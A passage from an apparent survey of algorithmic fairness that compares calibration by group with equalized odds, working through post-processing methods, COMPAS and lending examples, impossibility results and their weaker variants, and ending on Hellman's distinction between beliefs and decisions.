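The designer next needs calibrated scores that produce the target rates. Suppose a group's old scores take the values r₁, r₂ and so on, and that a share wᵢ of the group has the score rᵢ. Let Tᵢⱼ be the probability that someone with old score rᵢ receives new score rⱼ. For each group separately, the designer chooses these probabilities to minimize the average squared change in score,

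Σ wᵢ · Tᵢⱼ · (rᵢ − rⱼ)²,

subject to three constraints:

- Everyone receives a new score, so for each old score the probabilities add up to 1.
- The people who receive new score rⱼ have an average old score of rⱼ. Since the old score is calibrated, this makes the new one calibrated too.
- The group's positives receive new scores at or above the cutoff at the target true positive rate, and its negatives do so at the target false positive rate.

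The objective and the constraints are all linear in the Tᵢⱼ, so standard linear programming software can solve the problem. The average squared change is a natural objective because it equals the increase in mean squared error if the old score is the best possible one.

In the example, Stage 2 gives this result (assuming that 0.5 is one of the allowed scores):

| New score | People in L | People in H |
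|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,560, unchanged | 2,000, unchanged |
| 0.3 | 240, unchanged | 3,000, unchanged |
| 0.5 | 3,200 (2,560 from 0.4 and 640 from 0.9) | 1,250 (1,000 from 0.4 and 250 from 0.9) |
| 0.9 | none | 3,750, unchanged |

In both groups, half of the people at 0.5 are positives, so the new score is calibrated. Everyone who originally had 0.4 or 0.9 is now at or above the cutoff, which gives the target rates. The mean squared error rises from 0.118 to 0.127. The two-valued score from the previous section leads to the same decisions, but its mean squared error is 0.139 because it also gives the same score to people whose scores could have stayed different.

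### Why the method merges scores and uses lotteries

To raise someone's score from 0.4 to 0.5, a designer has to pool people at 0.4 with people at higher scores until the average is 0.5. Simply relabeling people at 0.4 would break calibration, because fewer than half of the people at 0.5 would then be positives. Reich and Vijaykumar's Proposition 8 gives the general result. If a calibrated score is computed from another calibrated score, with no further information about the outcome, each new score is the average old score of the people who receive it. This procedure can merge people with different risks, but it can separate people with the same old score only at random.

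Only 250 of the 4,000 people in H need a score of 0.9 to give the group the right average. The data provide no basis for choosing among the 4,000, so Stage 2 picks the 250 by lottery. The lottery is harmless at a cutoff of 0.5, which flags all 4,000 anyway.

Other lotteries do change decisions. Suppose that a false positive is twice as bad as a missed positive, which puts the cutoff at 2/3. The best equal error rates in the same population are then a false positive rate of 4.2% and a true positive rate of 37.9%. To reach them, the decision-maker has to flag a random 53% of the people in H whose risk is 90%. In L, the decision-maker has to flag everyone with a 90% risk and a random 18% of the people with a 40% risk. Some people in L are therefore flagged while people in H with more than twice their risk are not. The total harm from mistakes is 45% higher than with the original score.

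In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities, so Reich and Vijaykumar recommend calibrating the estimated score on a separate sample before applying the two stages. Both criteria then hold approximately, and the approximation improves as that sample gets larger. If no solution exists, a modified Stage 1 gives each group its own error rates and adds a penalty for the difference between them. The size of the penalty determines how much accuracy the decision-maker gives up for more equal rates.

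### The COMPAS application

Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They coded *not* reoffending as the positive outcome, so a "yes" decision labels someone low risk. They replaced each COMPAS score with the share of defendants of the same race and score who did not reoffend. To match ProPublica's division between low and higher scores, they used a cutoff of 0.54, which implies a cost ratio of 1.17. They report that the new scores are calibrated and eliminate the racial gap in error rates.

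The paper plots the resulting error rates instead of listing them, but the data still show that the solution is not one of the useless ones, in which everyone receives the same decision. In these data, 49% of Black defendants and 61% of white defendants did not reoffend. With a calibrated score, those are also the groups' average scores. If everyone were labeled low risk, the Black defendants' average would be 0.49, below the 0.54 cutoff for that label. If no one were, the white defendants' average would be 0.61, above the cutoff. Neither decision is therefore possible. A pure lottery fails for the same reason, because within each group, the people it labels low risk and the people it doesn't would have the same average score.

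ProPublica's counts also give an upper limit on the increase in weighted errors. The lottery described in the previous section, which changes the labels of some Black and some white defendants at random, satisfies both inequalities at this cutoff. It labels about 62% of non-reoffenders and 38% of reoffenders low risk in both groups. With false positives weighted by 1.17, the weighted error total is about 10% higher than under the original labels. Stage 1 can use all ten score levels, so the total for its solution is no higher.

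Reich and Vijaykumar demonstrated the method only on past data, and they appear to have fitted it and measured its results on the same people. The data came from ProPublica's two-year dataset, which probably overstates how many defendants reoffended.

### The lending application

The second application simulates a lender, using data from the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a US Census Bureau survey. The score predicts whether a person paid rent, mortgage and utilities in every month of 2016, based on survey answers from two years earlier. Group H is people with more than a high school education, and group L is everyone else. About 7% of H and 11% of L missed a payment. Reich and Vijaykumar assumed that approving a bad applicant is ten times as costly as rejecting a good one, so the lender approves only people with scores of at least 10/11, or about 0.91.

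The model was trained on about 18,000 adults, and the adjustment was tuned and evaluated on about 8,000 others. Here a true positive is an approved applicant who pays every bill.

| | Lender's loss | True positive rate, H / L | False positive rate, H / L | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no adjustment | 0.517 | 79.5% / 66.1% | 34.1% / 25.5% | 0.072 |
| All features, equal true positive rates, calibrated | 0.532 | 72.7% / 72.7% | 29.9% / 33.9% | 0.073 |
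| Sensitive features left out, no adjustment | 0.591 | 60.3% / 51.8% | 20.2% / 23.0% | 0.077 |

Reich and Vijaykumar equalized only the true positive rates, so the result is not full equalized odds. The false positive rates still differ by four percentage points, and the higher rate is now L's rather than H's, as it was before the adjustment.

Requiring calibration cost the lender nothing extra here. Hardt and colleagues' method for equal true positive rates, which adjusts decisions without producing a new score, had the same loss of 0.532. The increase from 0.517 to 0.532 is therefore the price of equal true positive rates. (That price may be somewhat higher than it looks. The group error rates and missed-payment rates in the paper imply a loss of about 0.50 without any adjustment, in which case equal true positive rates raised the loss by about 7% instead of 3%.)

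Full equalized odds also seems to have been possible. A false positive rate of 33.9% and a true positive rate of 72.7% would satisfy the conditions in the previous section for both groups. To reach these rates, the lender would have to approve more applicants in H who miss payments without approving more who pay. The reported rates imply a loss of about 0.55. Neither the lender nor L would gain from this change.

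Leaving out sensitive features gave the highest loss and the highest squared error. The false positive rates were lower, but so were the true positive rates, with a gap of 8.5 percentage points between the groups. This fits Reich and Vijaykumar's argument against deleting such features. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of demographic information, because the full model had over 2,000 variables, while the limited one had a hand-picked set of about 800 on assets, debts, income and employment. Much of the difference could come from the other variables.

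### More mistakes

A single cutoff on true risk minimizes the loss from decisions, so any rule that decides differently increases it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved this for pretrial detention in a 2017 paper. They also proved that the best rule that equalizes false positive rates generally uses a separate cutoff for each group.

Their proof helps explain where the lotteries come from. Suppose a rule detains some low-risk people in a group while releasing some high-risk people in the same group. The court could prevent more crime by releasing those low-risk people and detaining just enough of the high-risk people to keep the false positive rate unchanged. If only false positive rates have to match, the court should keep making such swaps until the rule becomes a risk cutoff within the group. But each swap also raises the group's true positive rate. Under full equalized odds, the court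 may have to forgo these swaps in a group with better predictions to keep its true positive rate equal to the other group's.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) uses diabetes screening to illustrate the harm of equalizing error rates. It estimates risk from age, body mass index and race, and assumes a recommendation to screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. Asian Americans have a higher rate of diabetes than white Americans (11% against 9%) and also a higher false positive rate (79% against 67%). Equalizing the false positive rates would leave patients worse off, because it would mean screening some white patients whose risk is too low to justify a test, not screening some Asian patients whose risk is high enough, or both.

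They also prove that this conflict is the normal case. For almost every set of risk distributions with densities, no cost-minimizing decision has equal false positive rates. The four-score example at a cutoff of 0.4, where both criteria hold at no cost, is an exception that a small change in either group's distribution would eliminate.

Reich and Vijaykumar accept this loss and try to keep it small. How acceptable it is depends partly on who bears it. In the screening example, a decision that does less harm is better for the patient. But a defendant who would not reoffend gains nothing from being detained, even if the rule that detains him minimizes the total harm to society.

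Equalizing error rates can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In the four-score example at a cutoff of 0.5, the original score flags 0.8% of the negatives in L and 8% of those in H. The new score flags 20% in both. If a flag means detention, innocent people in both groups are worse off, and the disparity is gone only because L's rate rose more than H's. In return, the new score flags 80% of the positives in each group. A court that cared mainly about false positives would need to give them more weight in Stage 1, which would raise the cutoff.

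### A flag that means different things

Under the new score, 50% of flagged people in L are positives, compared with 80% in H. Anyone who learns only that a person was flagged, such as a later employer or a parole board, would have a reason to consider the person's group.

The score limits the damage because it shows how risky each flagged person is. In H, 1,250 flagged people have a score of 0.5 and 3,750 have 0.9. Readers can interpret a score of 0.5 the same way for both groups, but this helps only if they see the score along with the flag.

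Benger and Ligett solve the reverse problem of turning a score that is calibrated by group into decisions with equal positive predictive values and equal false omission rates, so that a flag means the same thing in every group. Their algorithm flags the highest scores first and may use a lottery, either at the last score it reaches or mixed into the whole decision. Among the decisions that meet these conditions, it can also find the one that comes closest to equal error rates.

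Error rates can remain far apart between groups, as the four-score population shows. Under one decision there, about 66% of flagged people and 14% of unflagged people are positives in both groups. But the true positive rate is 41% in L and 92% in H, and the false positive rate is 5% in L and 47% in H.

### Different treatment for the same risk

With a lottery, two people in the same group with the same estimated risk can receive different decisions. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in Hardt and colleagues' method, which gives everyone between a group's two cutoffs the same chance of a "yes".

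In the credit example, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. The lotteries also differ by group. Some Black applicants have a 97.2% chance of approval, and no white applicant has exactly that chance.

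Small and colleagues replace the fixed chance with a curve that rises smoothly between the two cutoffs. People with similar scores have similar chances, and a better score always improves them. On credit data covering four racial groups, and on COMPAS data divided by race and sex, the curves kept the group error rates equal without losing accuracy. The curves make the lottery less arbitrary, but two people with the same score can still get different results.

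As a partial safeguard, Stage 2 of Reich and Vijaykumar's method penalizes large changes in score more heavily than small ones, so it avoids moving people far unless the target rates require it. In the example with a cutoff of 2/3, once Stage 1 has fixed the rates, about 1,900 people in H with a 90% risk have to end up below the cutoff, whatever Stage 2 does.

A lottery also makes a system harder to audit. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a widely used implementation of group-specific cutoffs in Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit. Even after Narla fixed the random seeds of the underlying models, results varied between otherwise identical runs because the adjustment had a separate seed that also had to be set. In a live system, an applicant rejected in one run might be accepted in the next.

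### Using group membership

The designer needs to know each person's group, because Stage 2 changes scores differently in L and H. In the example, everyone in L with an old score of 0.9 drops to 0.5, but only one in sixteen people in H with that old score does.

This may be illegal. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues explain that the US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause restricts government policies that explicitly refer to protected categories such as race, and that various statutes impose similar limits on private companies. Some US states also forbid car insurers to use gender when setting prices, although men and women have different accident rates.

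But leaving out group membership can break calibration, one of the two criteria the method is supposed to satisfy. In Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues' diabetes data, a model without race underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. A nominal cutoff of 1.5% then corresponds to an actual risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. COMPAS scores, which ignore gender, have the same problem. About 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffend, compared with 65% of men, so a court that treats women and men with the same score alike holds women to a stricter standard.

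This is a good argument for using group membership to estimate risk, but it doesn't fully justify Stage 2. Adding race to the diabetes model makes each patient's estimate more accurate, whereas Stage 2 uses group membership to make some estimates less accurate so that the resulting decisions have equal error rates. Someone could reasonably accept the first use and reject the second.

### A decision-maker who knows more

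The method relies on the decision-maker knowing nothing about risk beyond the new score. The 2,560 people in L whose risk is 40% receive a score of 0.5, which is just enough to flag them. A decision-maker who sees the original estimates and considers both mistakes equally bad would flag none of them. The error rates for positives would then return to 28.8% and 72%.

Keeping the original score secret may not be enough, because a judge with the case file or a loan officer with the application may still be able to tell some of these people apart. The incentive to flag is especially easily lost in L, where everyone flagged has a score exactly at the cutoff. Flagging and not flagging have the same expected cost at that score, so any additional hint can change the decision.

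Reich and Vijaykumar answer that a decision-maker who has only the new score and the person's group has no reason to deviate, because the score is calibrated by group. This is a real advantage over scores with group-specific distortions, which a decision-maker could learn to correct. However, it requires an institution to withhold information it has, which the next section discusses.

### Calibrated scores that hide discrimination

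The merging in Stage 2 resembles a known way to discriminate with calibrated scores. Becker and colleagues point out that someone can give high-risk and low-risk members of a group the same intermediate score without violating sufficiency. The low-risk members then receive a score that overstates their risk.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues describe a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants. In their example, Black and white applicants from the same ZIP code default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in ZIP codes with higher default rates. The bank can estimate risk from ZIP code alone, ignoring income, savings and credit history. Its scores are calibrated for both races, yet it can use them to reject nearly all Black applicants, including many it would have found creditworthy using the rest of its data. The bank loses money by doing this, which is a sign that prejudice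 rather than profit explains the policy.

The same thing can happen by accident. In a second example, age and body mass index are measured poorly for Asian patients, which pulls their estimated risks toward the group average. The scores are still calibrated, but the share of Asian patients above the 1.5% screening cutoff rises from 81% to 97%, so more of them take unnecessary tests.

Someone who sees only the new scores, the groups and the outcomes can't tell Stage 2 from these cases by checking calibration. In all of them, the scores are correct on average and coarser than they need to be. Checking for equal error rates helps to some extent, because the bank in the ZIP code example would probably fail that test. But equal error rates at one cutoff don't rule out unnecessary merging. The two-valued score, for example, passes both tests even though it discards more information than Stage 2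 does.

A better check would compare the new score with the best one available from the same data. Stage 2 keeps the gap between them as small as the target rates allow, while the bank has no such limit. In the lending application, average squared error rose only from 0.072 to 0.073. That average can hide large changes for a few people, so an auditor would also want to see whose scores changed and in which direction. These checks require access to the original scores or the data behind them.

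### Adjusting the decision instead

Instead of coarsening the score, an institution can keep the best one and make the adjustment when it decides. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) takes this approach, starting from a "multicalibrated" score, which is calibrated in many groups at once, even if the groups overlap. For a variety of fairness constraints, the best decision rule is then to compare the score with a cutoff that depends on one number per group.

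That makes overlapping groups much easier to handle. Reich and Vijaykumar treat every combination of attributes as a separate group, so ten yes-or-no attributes could require 1,024 separate linear programs. The multicalibrated approach would need one number for each group whose error rates matter. It also leaves the score intact, so an institution can later relax, tighten or replace the fairness constraint. After Stage 2, someone who has only the new score cannot undo the merging. But under the multicalibrated approach, people in different groups with the same score may face different cutoffs, which Reich and Vijaykumar designed their method to avoid.

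Calibration also helps with this approach. In experiments in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), adjusting the decisions of calibrated models produced fairer results than adjusting those of uncalibrated ones. Methods that build fairness into training could be more accurate, but in most cases they did not reach the same level of fairness.

Results from one dataset may not carry over to another. Narla ran Fairlearn's adjustment in eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. It reduced disparity in 9 of 14 cases with a large initial gap, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where the gap was already small. In each of the other five large-gap cases, the adjustment reduced disparity after Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cutoffs on separate data. These counts are based on gaps in how often each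 group receives a "yes", so they are only indirect evidence about equalized odds. They suggest that adjusting a nearly fair model may make it less fair.

Method names can also be misleading. AIF360, another open-source toolkit, includes a method called "Calibrated Equalized Odds". According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on such methods, it implements the proposal by Pleiss and colleagues, not the one by Reich and Vijaykumar. The method replaces some people's scores with their group's base rate, which preserves calibration but makes the scores less accurate for one group. It aims for a relaxed version of equalized odds but doesn't guarantee it.

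In the four-score population, replacing scores in this way could not fully equalize the average scores of either positives or negatives. Positives average 0.483 in L and 0.735 in H, and giving everyone in H that group's base rate would lower H's average only to 0.5, still above L's. Negatives average 0.129 in L and 0.265 in H, and giving everyone in L that group's base rate would raise L's average only to 0.2, still below H's. Stage 2 avoids this problem by targeting the error rates at a single cutoff instead of the average scores.

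## What if both criteria are applied to the same output?

A judge who reads scores directly, with no cutoff, may want them to be balanced as well as calibrated by group. An employer who sees only a flag may want it to have the same predictive values and the same error rates in every group. The theorems show that neither combination is possible when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. They don't show how large the violations must be or which weaker criteria can be met.

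### The size of the conflict

Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity, applied earlier to the four-score example, gives the size. For any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole,

weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × (H's share of all positives − H's share of all negatives).

Miscalibration at a given score is the share of positives among H members with that score minus the share among L members with that score. Imbalance for a given outcome is the average score of H members with that outcome minus the average score of L members with that outcome. The weight on each difference is the share of the population with that score or outcome, multiplied by H's share of those people and by L's share of them.

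Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise together. The proof splits covariances into a part within categories and a part between them. Let G be 1 for members of H and 0 for members of L.

1. Split Cov(Y, G) by score. The part within scores is the weighted miscalibration. Because the score is calibrated overall, the part between scores equals Cov(R, G). So weighted miscalibration = Cov(Y, G) − Cov(R, G).
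2. Split Cov(R, G) by outcome. The part within outcomes is the weighted imbalance. The part between outcomes is v·d·s, where v is the variance of Y, d is the average score of positives minus that of negatives, and s is the difference in H's shares. So weighted imbalance = Cov(R, G) − v·d·s.
3. Cov(Y, G) equals v·s. Adding the two results therefore gives v·s·(1 − d).
4. For a score that is calibrated overall, v·(1 − d) is the mean squared error.

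In the four-score example, as shown earlier, both sides come to 0.039. Positives contribute 0.018 of this and negatives 0.021.

Elzayn and Goldin also derive a version for decisions. They treat a flag as a score with two possible values, the positive predictive value and the false omission rate of the whole population. Group differences in these two rates replace miscalibration. Group differences in true and false positive rates, multiplied by the gap between the two values, replace imbalance.

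At the cutoff of 0.4, the example's decision has a total of 0.050, all of it from unequal predictive values and false omission rates, because the error rates match. The score's total of 0.039 comes entirely from imbalance.

In ProPublica's counts for COMPAS, the decision's total is 0.026. Unequal error rates account for 56% of it, and unequal predictive values and false omission rates for 44%. The error-rate gaps are about 20 percentage points, while the other two are only four and six. The shares are still close because the identity multiplies the error-rate gaps by 0.30, the difference in rearrest rates between flagged and unflagged defendants.

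### What the identity implies for accuracy

The difference in H's shares is a fact about the population, so a developer can reduce the total only by reducing the mean squared error. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements. A change that leaves accuracy the same can only move violations from one criterion to another, and a change that lowers accuracy adds to them, as the coarser scores in the previous section show. Stage 2 raised the four-score population's total from 0.039 to 0.042, and the two-valued score raised it to 0.046, all of which was imbalance.

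However, the identity adds signed differences, so a gap against H can cancel a gap against L. A smaller total doesn't guarantee that any particular gap is smaller. If base rates are equal, the total is zero for every score, including scores with large gaps in opposite directions.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and three other datasets, training four kinds of model with more and more features. The measured totals closely followed the mean squared error. Fairness methods from Fairlearn and AIF360 tended to reduce one kind of violation while increasing the other. They also tended to lower accuracy, which raised the total. When Elzayn and Goldin penalized imbalance among positives in the COMPAS data, the imbalance among negatives grew until it had changed sign.

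### Outcomes with more than two values

The conflict can disappear if the outcome is not yes-or-no. In Elzayn and Goldin's counterexample, the outcome is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the data show only whether it is above one half. The best score is 0.75 for people in the upper half and 0.25 for people in the lower half. One group, H, makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and within each half its members are spread evenly, like everyone else.

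The average outcome is 0.7 in H and 0.3 in L, and the score is off by as much as 0.25. But people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups, and everyone with the same outcome gets the same score.

This works because the groups differ only in how often their members are in the upper half, and the score perfectly predicts who is. Elzayn and Goldin's general conditions for such cases similarly imply that a person's features are enough to tell exactly how common each group is among people with the same outcome. The counterexamples therefore closely resemble the perfect-prediction exception.

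The impossibility returns if H's share never falls (or never rises) as the outcome rises, and the average score never changes by more than the outcome does. The example breaks the second condition, because the score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at one half.

### Keeping calibration and equalizing one cost

A developer who requires a calibrated score can still equalize one measure of error between groups. Pleiss and colleagues define this measure for each group as a weighted sum of the average score of its negatives and the average distance between 1 and the score of its positives. If all the weight is on the first average, equalizing the measure means that negatives have the same average score in both groups.

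Their method starts with the best available calibrated scores and leaves the group with the higher cost alone. In the other group, it chooses a random share α of the members and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, where

α = (higher cost − lower cost) / (cost if everyone in the lower-cost group had its base rate − lower cost).

The scores stay calibrated because the share of positives among randomly chosen members equals the base rate. The method fails if α would have to exceed 1.

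As the previous section showed, the method fails in the four-score population if the aim is to equalize the average for positives alone or for negatives alone. It works with equal weights on the two averages. The costs start at 0.646 in L and 0.530 in H, and giving a random 25% of H a score of 0.5 raises H's cost to 0.646. The gap among positives shrinks from 0.252 to 0.194, but the gap among negatives grows from 0.136 to 0.194, and the identity's total rises to 0.044. The change also makes the false positive rates unequal at the cutoff of 0.4. Everyone with the new score of 0.5 is flagged, so H's rate doubles from 20% to 40%, while L's stays at 20%.

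Pleiss and colleagues raise two objections to their own method. It equalizes costs by making predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and it withholds information about people chosen at random, who may reasonably feel cheated. They show that the first problem is unavoidable if nobody can improve the higher-cost group's score, because every calibrated solution then has at least as much error as theirs.

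*Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart 2022) describes a further complaint about base-rate scores. Someone who will not reoffend can receive a higher risk score than someone who will, merely because the first person belongs to a group with a higher base rate.

A calibrated score that equalizes one error cost across two groups cannot also equalize a second, different cost unless prediction is perfect. Within each group, the average score among negatives determines the average score among positives, so one number describes the group's errors. Equalizing the first cost fixes the ratio between the two groups' numbers. Equalizing the second would require a different ratio, so both costs can be equal only if both numbers are zero.

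Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets:

| Prediction | Groups | Cost to equalize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Women and men | Underestimation of positives | Possible, but widened the gap among negatives |
| Heart condition | Middle-aged adults and seniors | Both kinds of error, with missed conditions counting three times as much | Possible with little change |
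| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Black and white defendants | Overestimation of negatives | Impossible |

On COMPAS, even if every white defendant had been given the white base rate as a score, white non-reoffenders would still have had a lower average score than Black non-reoffenders. Pleiss and colleagues say that calibration here is "completely incompatible with any error-rate constraints". That is too strong if error rates are measured on decisions made from the score. In ProPublica's counts, as shown earlier, a calibrated score could have produced equal error rates at any common cutoff from about 0.40 to 0.51.

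### Deferring some of the decisions

*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that can defer some people to another process, such as a hearing or a further medical test. The system uses a score that is calibrated by group and defers people at random, with probabilities that depend on score and group, so that the remaining members of both groups have the same distribution of scores. Among those remaining people, any decision rule that ignores group membership has the same predictive values and the same error rates in both groups.

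The deferral method relies on the theorems' exception for equal base rates. It defers cases at random among group members with the same score, so the remaining scores are still calibrated. Two groups with calibrated scores and the same distribution of scores must have the same base rate. The method therefore moves the whole difference in base rates into the deferred cases.

In the four-score population, the simplest version keeps the smaller of the two groups' counts at each score: 2,000 people at 0.05, 240 at 0.3, 1,000 at 0.4 and 640 at 0.9. That leaves 3,880 people in each group, 30% of them positives. It defers the other 6,120 in each group, whose base rates are 14% in L and 63% in H. Whoever decides those cases faces a wider gap than the original one between 20% and 50%.

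Canetti and colleagues applied several versions to the COMPAS scores of 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants:

| Who can be deferred | What is equal among the rest | Share of all cases deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Middle scores in both groups | Predictive values and false omission rates, approximately | Under 20% |
| Black defendants only | Both of these and both error rates | About 36% |
| White defendants only | Both of these and both error rates | About 25% |
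| The same share of each group | Both of these and both error rates | About 25% |

The first version defers the people for whom the score is least informative, but its cutoffs are stricter for Black defendants. The other three mostly defer people with very high or very low scores, where the two distributions differ most, so a court using them would defer many of its clearest cases.

Deferral can also harm the people whose cases are deferred. A defendant may stay in jail until the next hearing, and a delayed loan can hurt a poor applicant who would have repaid it. Error rates among the decided cases may not fully reflect this harm. For example, a system that flags half of a group's negatives has a false positive rate among decided cases of 50% if it defers none of the other negatives and 100% if it defers all of them.

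The theorems still apply to the process as a whole, including the second stage. Canetti and colleagues suggest that the process could nonetheless be procedurally fair if the second stage never errs. That condition is more plausible for a reliable medical test than for a judge, who may also be biased.

### Weaker forms of calibration

Someone who considers balance essential could weaken calibration instead, for example to sufficiency. Stewart cautions that a score can then be wrong in the same way for every group. If half of the people in each group with a score of 0.8 reoffend, sufficiency holds, but the score overstates their risk.

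The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a different weakening of calibration, Base Rate Tracking, the condition mentioned after the proof of Theorem 1.1. It allows average scores to differ from base rates, but only by the same amount in every group. The average scores of two groups should therefore differ only as much as their actual risks do. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that this condition is strictly weaker than calibration but still conflicts with balance.

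This proof follows Matsui Smola and Smola. Under balance, positives have an average score of y and negatives an average score of x in both groups, so a group with base rate p has an average score of x + p·(y − x). The groups' average scores therefore differ by y − x times the difference in base rates. Base Rate Tracking requires them to differ by exactly the difference in base rates, so y − x must be 1. Every positive must then have a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0.

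Nielsen and Stewart propose Spanning, which requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in the group. It rules out, for instance, giving everyone in a group with a 25% base rate a score above 0.25. Spanning is compatible with balance, as their example with three people in each group shows:

| | Scores of positives | Scores of negatives | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
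| Group 1 | 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Group 2 | 2/3, 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In both groups, scores average 2/3 for positives and 1/3 for negatives, and each base rate is just within its group's range. The example is less impressive than it looks because every outcome can be inferred from its score, so relabeling 2/3 as 1 and 1/3 as 0 would make every prediction correct.

Spanning and balance can also hold when predictions are wrong. In Nielsen and Stewart's second example, scores are either 0 or 1, and half of the positives in each group score 0. The four-score decision is another example if flagged people score 1 and everyone else scores 0. Balance holds because the error rates are equal, and Spanning holds because every base rate lies between 0 and 1. But a score of 1 then corresponds to a 50% risk in L and an 80% risk in H. Spanning is so weak that every yes-or-no decision satisfies it, as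 long as the decision flags some but not all people in each group.

Nielsen and Stewart don't propose Spanning as sufficient for fairness. They consider the objection that a developer could satisfy it by giving one person in each group a 0 and another a 1. They answer that this might violate balance, and that nobody can guarantee both conditions this way without knowing the outcomes. In large groups, though, giving everyone a 0 or 1 at random comes very close to guaranteeing both. Positives and negatives average about 0.5 in every group and Spanning holds, although the scores are useless for prediction.

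### Small violations

Many practitioners would accept error rates that differ by a few percentage points. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examine how much this tolerance helps when false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values should all be similar across groups. They divided all rates into one-point steps and counted the arithmetically possible combinations. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a ten-point tolerance. With a five-point tolerance, there were many solutions for base rates up to about 20 points apart, especially when the base rates were near 50%.

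Bell and colleagues also give a formula for a version with accuracy in place of positive predictive value. For base rates of 30% and 50% and a tolerance of five points, it implies that three quarters of all pairs of error rates are feasible. But equal accuracy doesn't conflict with equalized odds. The four-score decision satisfies both exactly, with 2,000 mistakes among the 10,000 people in each group.

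They then turned to five real datasets, covering exams in Ukraine, school performance in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and US census data. For each combination of an outcome and a sensitive attribute, they searched for a list of people to flag, 30% of them wrongly, that met all three conditions within a small tolerance. They found one for 29 of 32 combinations. Here are some of the results:

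| Outcome | Groups | Base rates | List lengths that work (share of all people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Women, men | 44%, 49% | All |
| Math exam | Rural, urban | 40%, 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Travel time | Four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes | Women, men | 90%, 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam | Rural, urban | 27%, 9% | None |

Small gaps are easy to achieve with short lists, so the diabetes result is less remarkable than it seems, even with base rates 45 points apart. If a list flags 5% of the patients and 30% of those flagged are negative, it contains only about 6% of all positives and 4% of all negatives, so neither error rate can differ much between groups. More importantly, the search used the true outcomes to choose whom to flag. It shows that suitable lists exist, but not that a model could find them from the available features. Bell and colleagues leave that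 as an open problem.

These findings don't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate theorem. With a tolerance of 5%, that theorem imposes no limits when base rates are less than about 32 percentage points apart. When applied to decisions, it also assumes similar false omission rates, which Bell and colleagues don't require. The invented decisions below show how much that assumption matters. Each group has 1,000 people, and the base rates are 40% in L and 60% in H.

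| | Decision A: L | Decision A: H | Decision B: L | Decision B: H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 6% | 11% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| False negative rate | 35% | 40% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 88% | 89% | 86% | 90% |
| False omission rate | 20% | 40% | 10% | 14% |

Decision A meets Bell and colleagues' three conditions with a tolerance of five points. But the rates are low, so gaps within that tolerance can still be large relative to them. An unflagged person in H is twice as likely to be a positive as one in L, and a negative in H is almost twice as likely to be flagged as one in L.

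Decision B keeps all four gaps within five points, which requires much better predictions. Elzayn and Goldin's identity for decisions implies that, with these groups, any decision that does this and is equally accurate for positives and negatives overall must be right at least 88% of the time. That minimum falls to 75% if gaps of up to ten points are allowed, and rises to 95% if the limit is two points. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time in ProPublica's counts. The same identity implies that no decision with COMPAS's overall numbers of correct and incorrect flags could have kept all four gaps between Black and white defendants below eight points.

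## Which criterion should govern scores, and which decisions?

Even if a system can satisfy both calibration by group and equalized odds, fairness might not require either. A natural proposal is to require calibration for scores and equalized odds for decisions. The reasoning is that a score is like a belief and should fit the evidence, whereas decisions distribute benefits and harms. Several authors separate predictions from decisions, but few propose exactly this pair of criteria.

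### Beliefs and decisions

The law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that what we should believe and what we should do depend on different things. In one of her examples, a mother finds a bat in the house where her baby lives. The baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, but the pediatrician recommends rabies shots because the disease is fatal without early treatment. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues, because only the criminal standard rests on the view that a wrong verdict against John is much worse than the opposite mistake.

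When predictive values are equal across groups, people can know how much confidence to have in a result without knowing someone's group. Hellman concludes that equal predictive values matter mainly for belief, and she tests this with the example of an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Whether the exam is unfair to men depends on the kind of errors it makes. If it gives good grades to some unprepared men, well-prepared men can't stand out from them, and neither can well-prepared women if nobody who reads the grades knows the students' sex.

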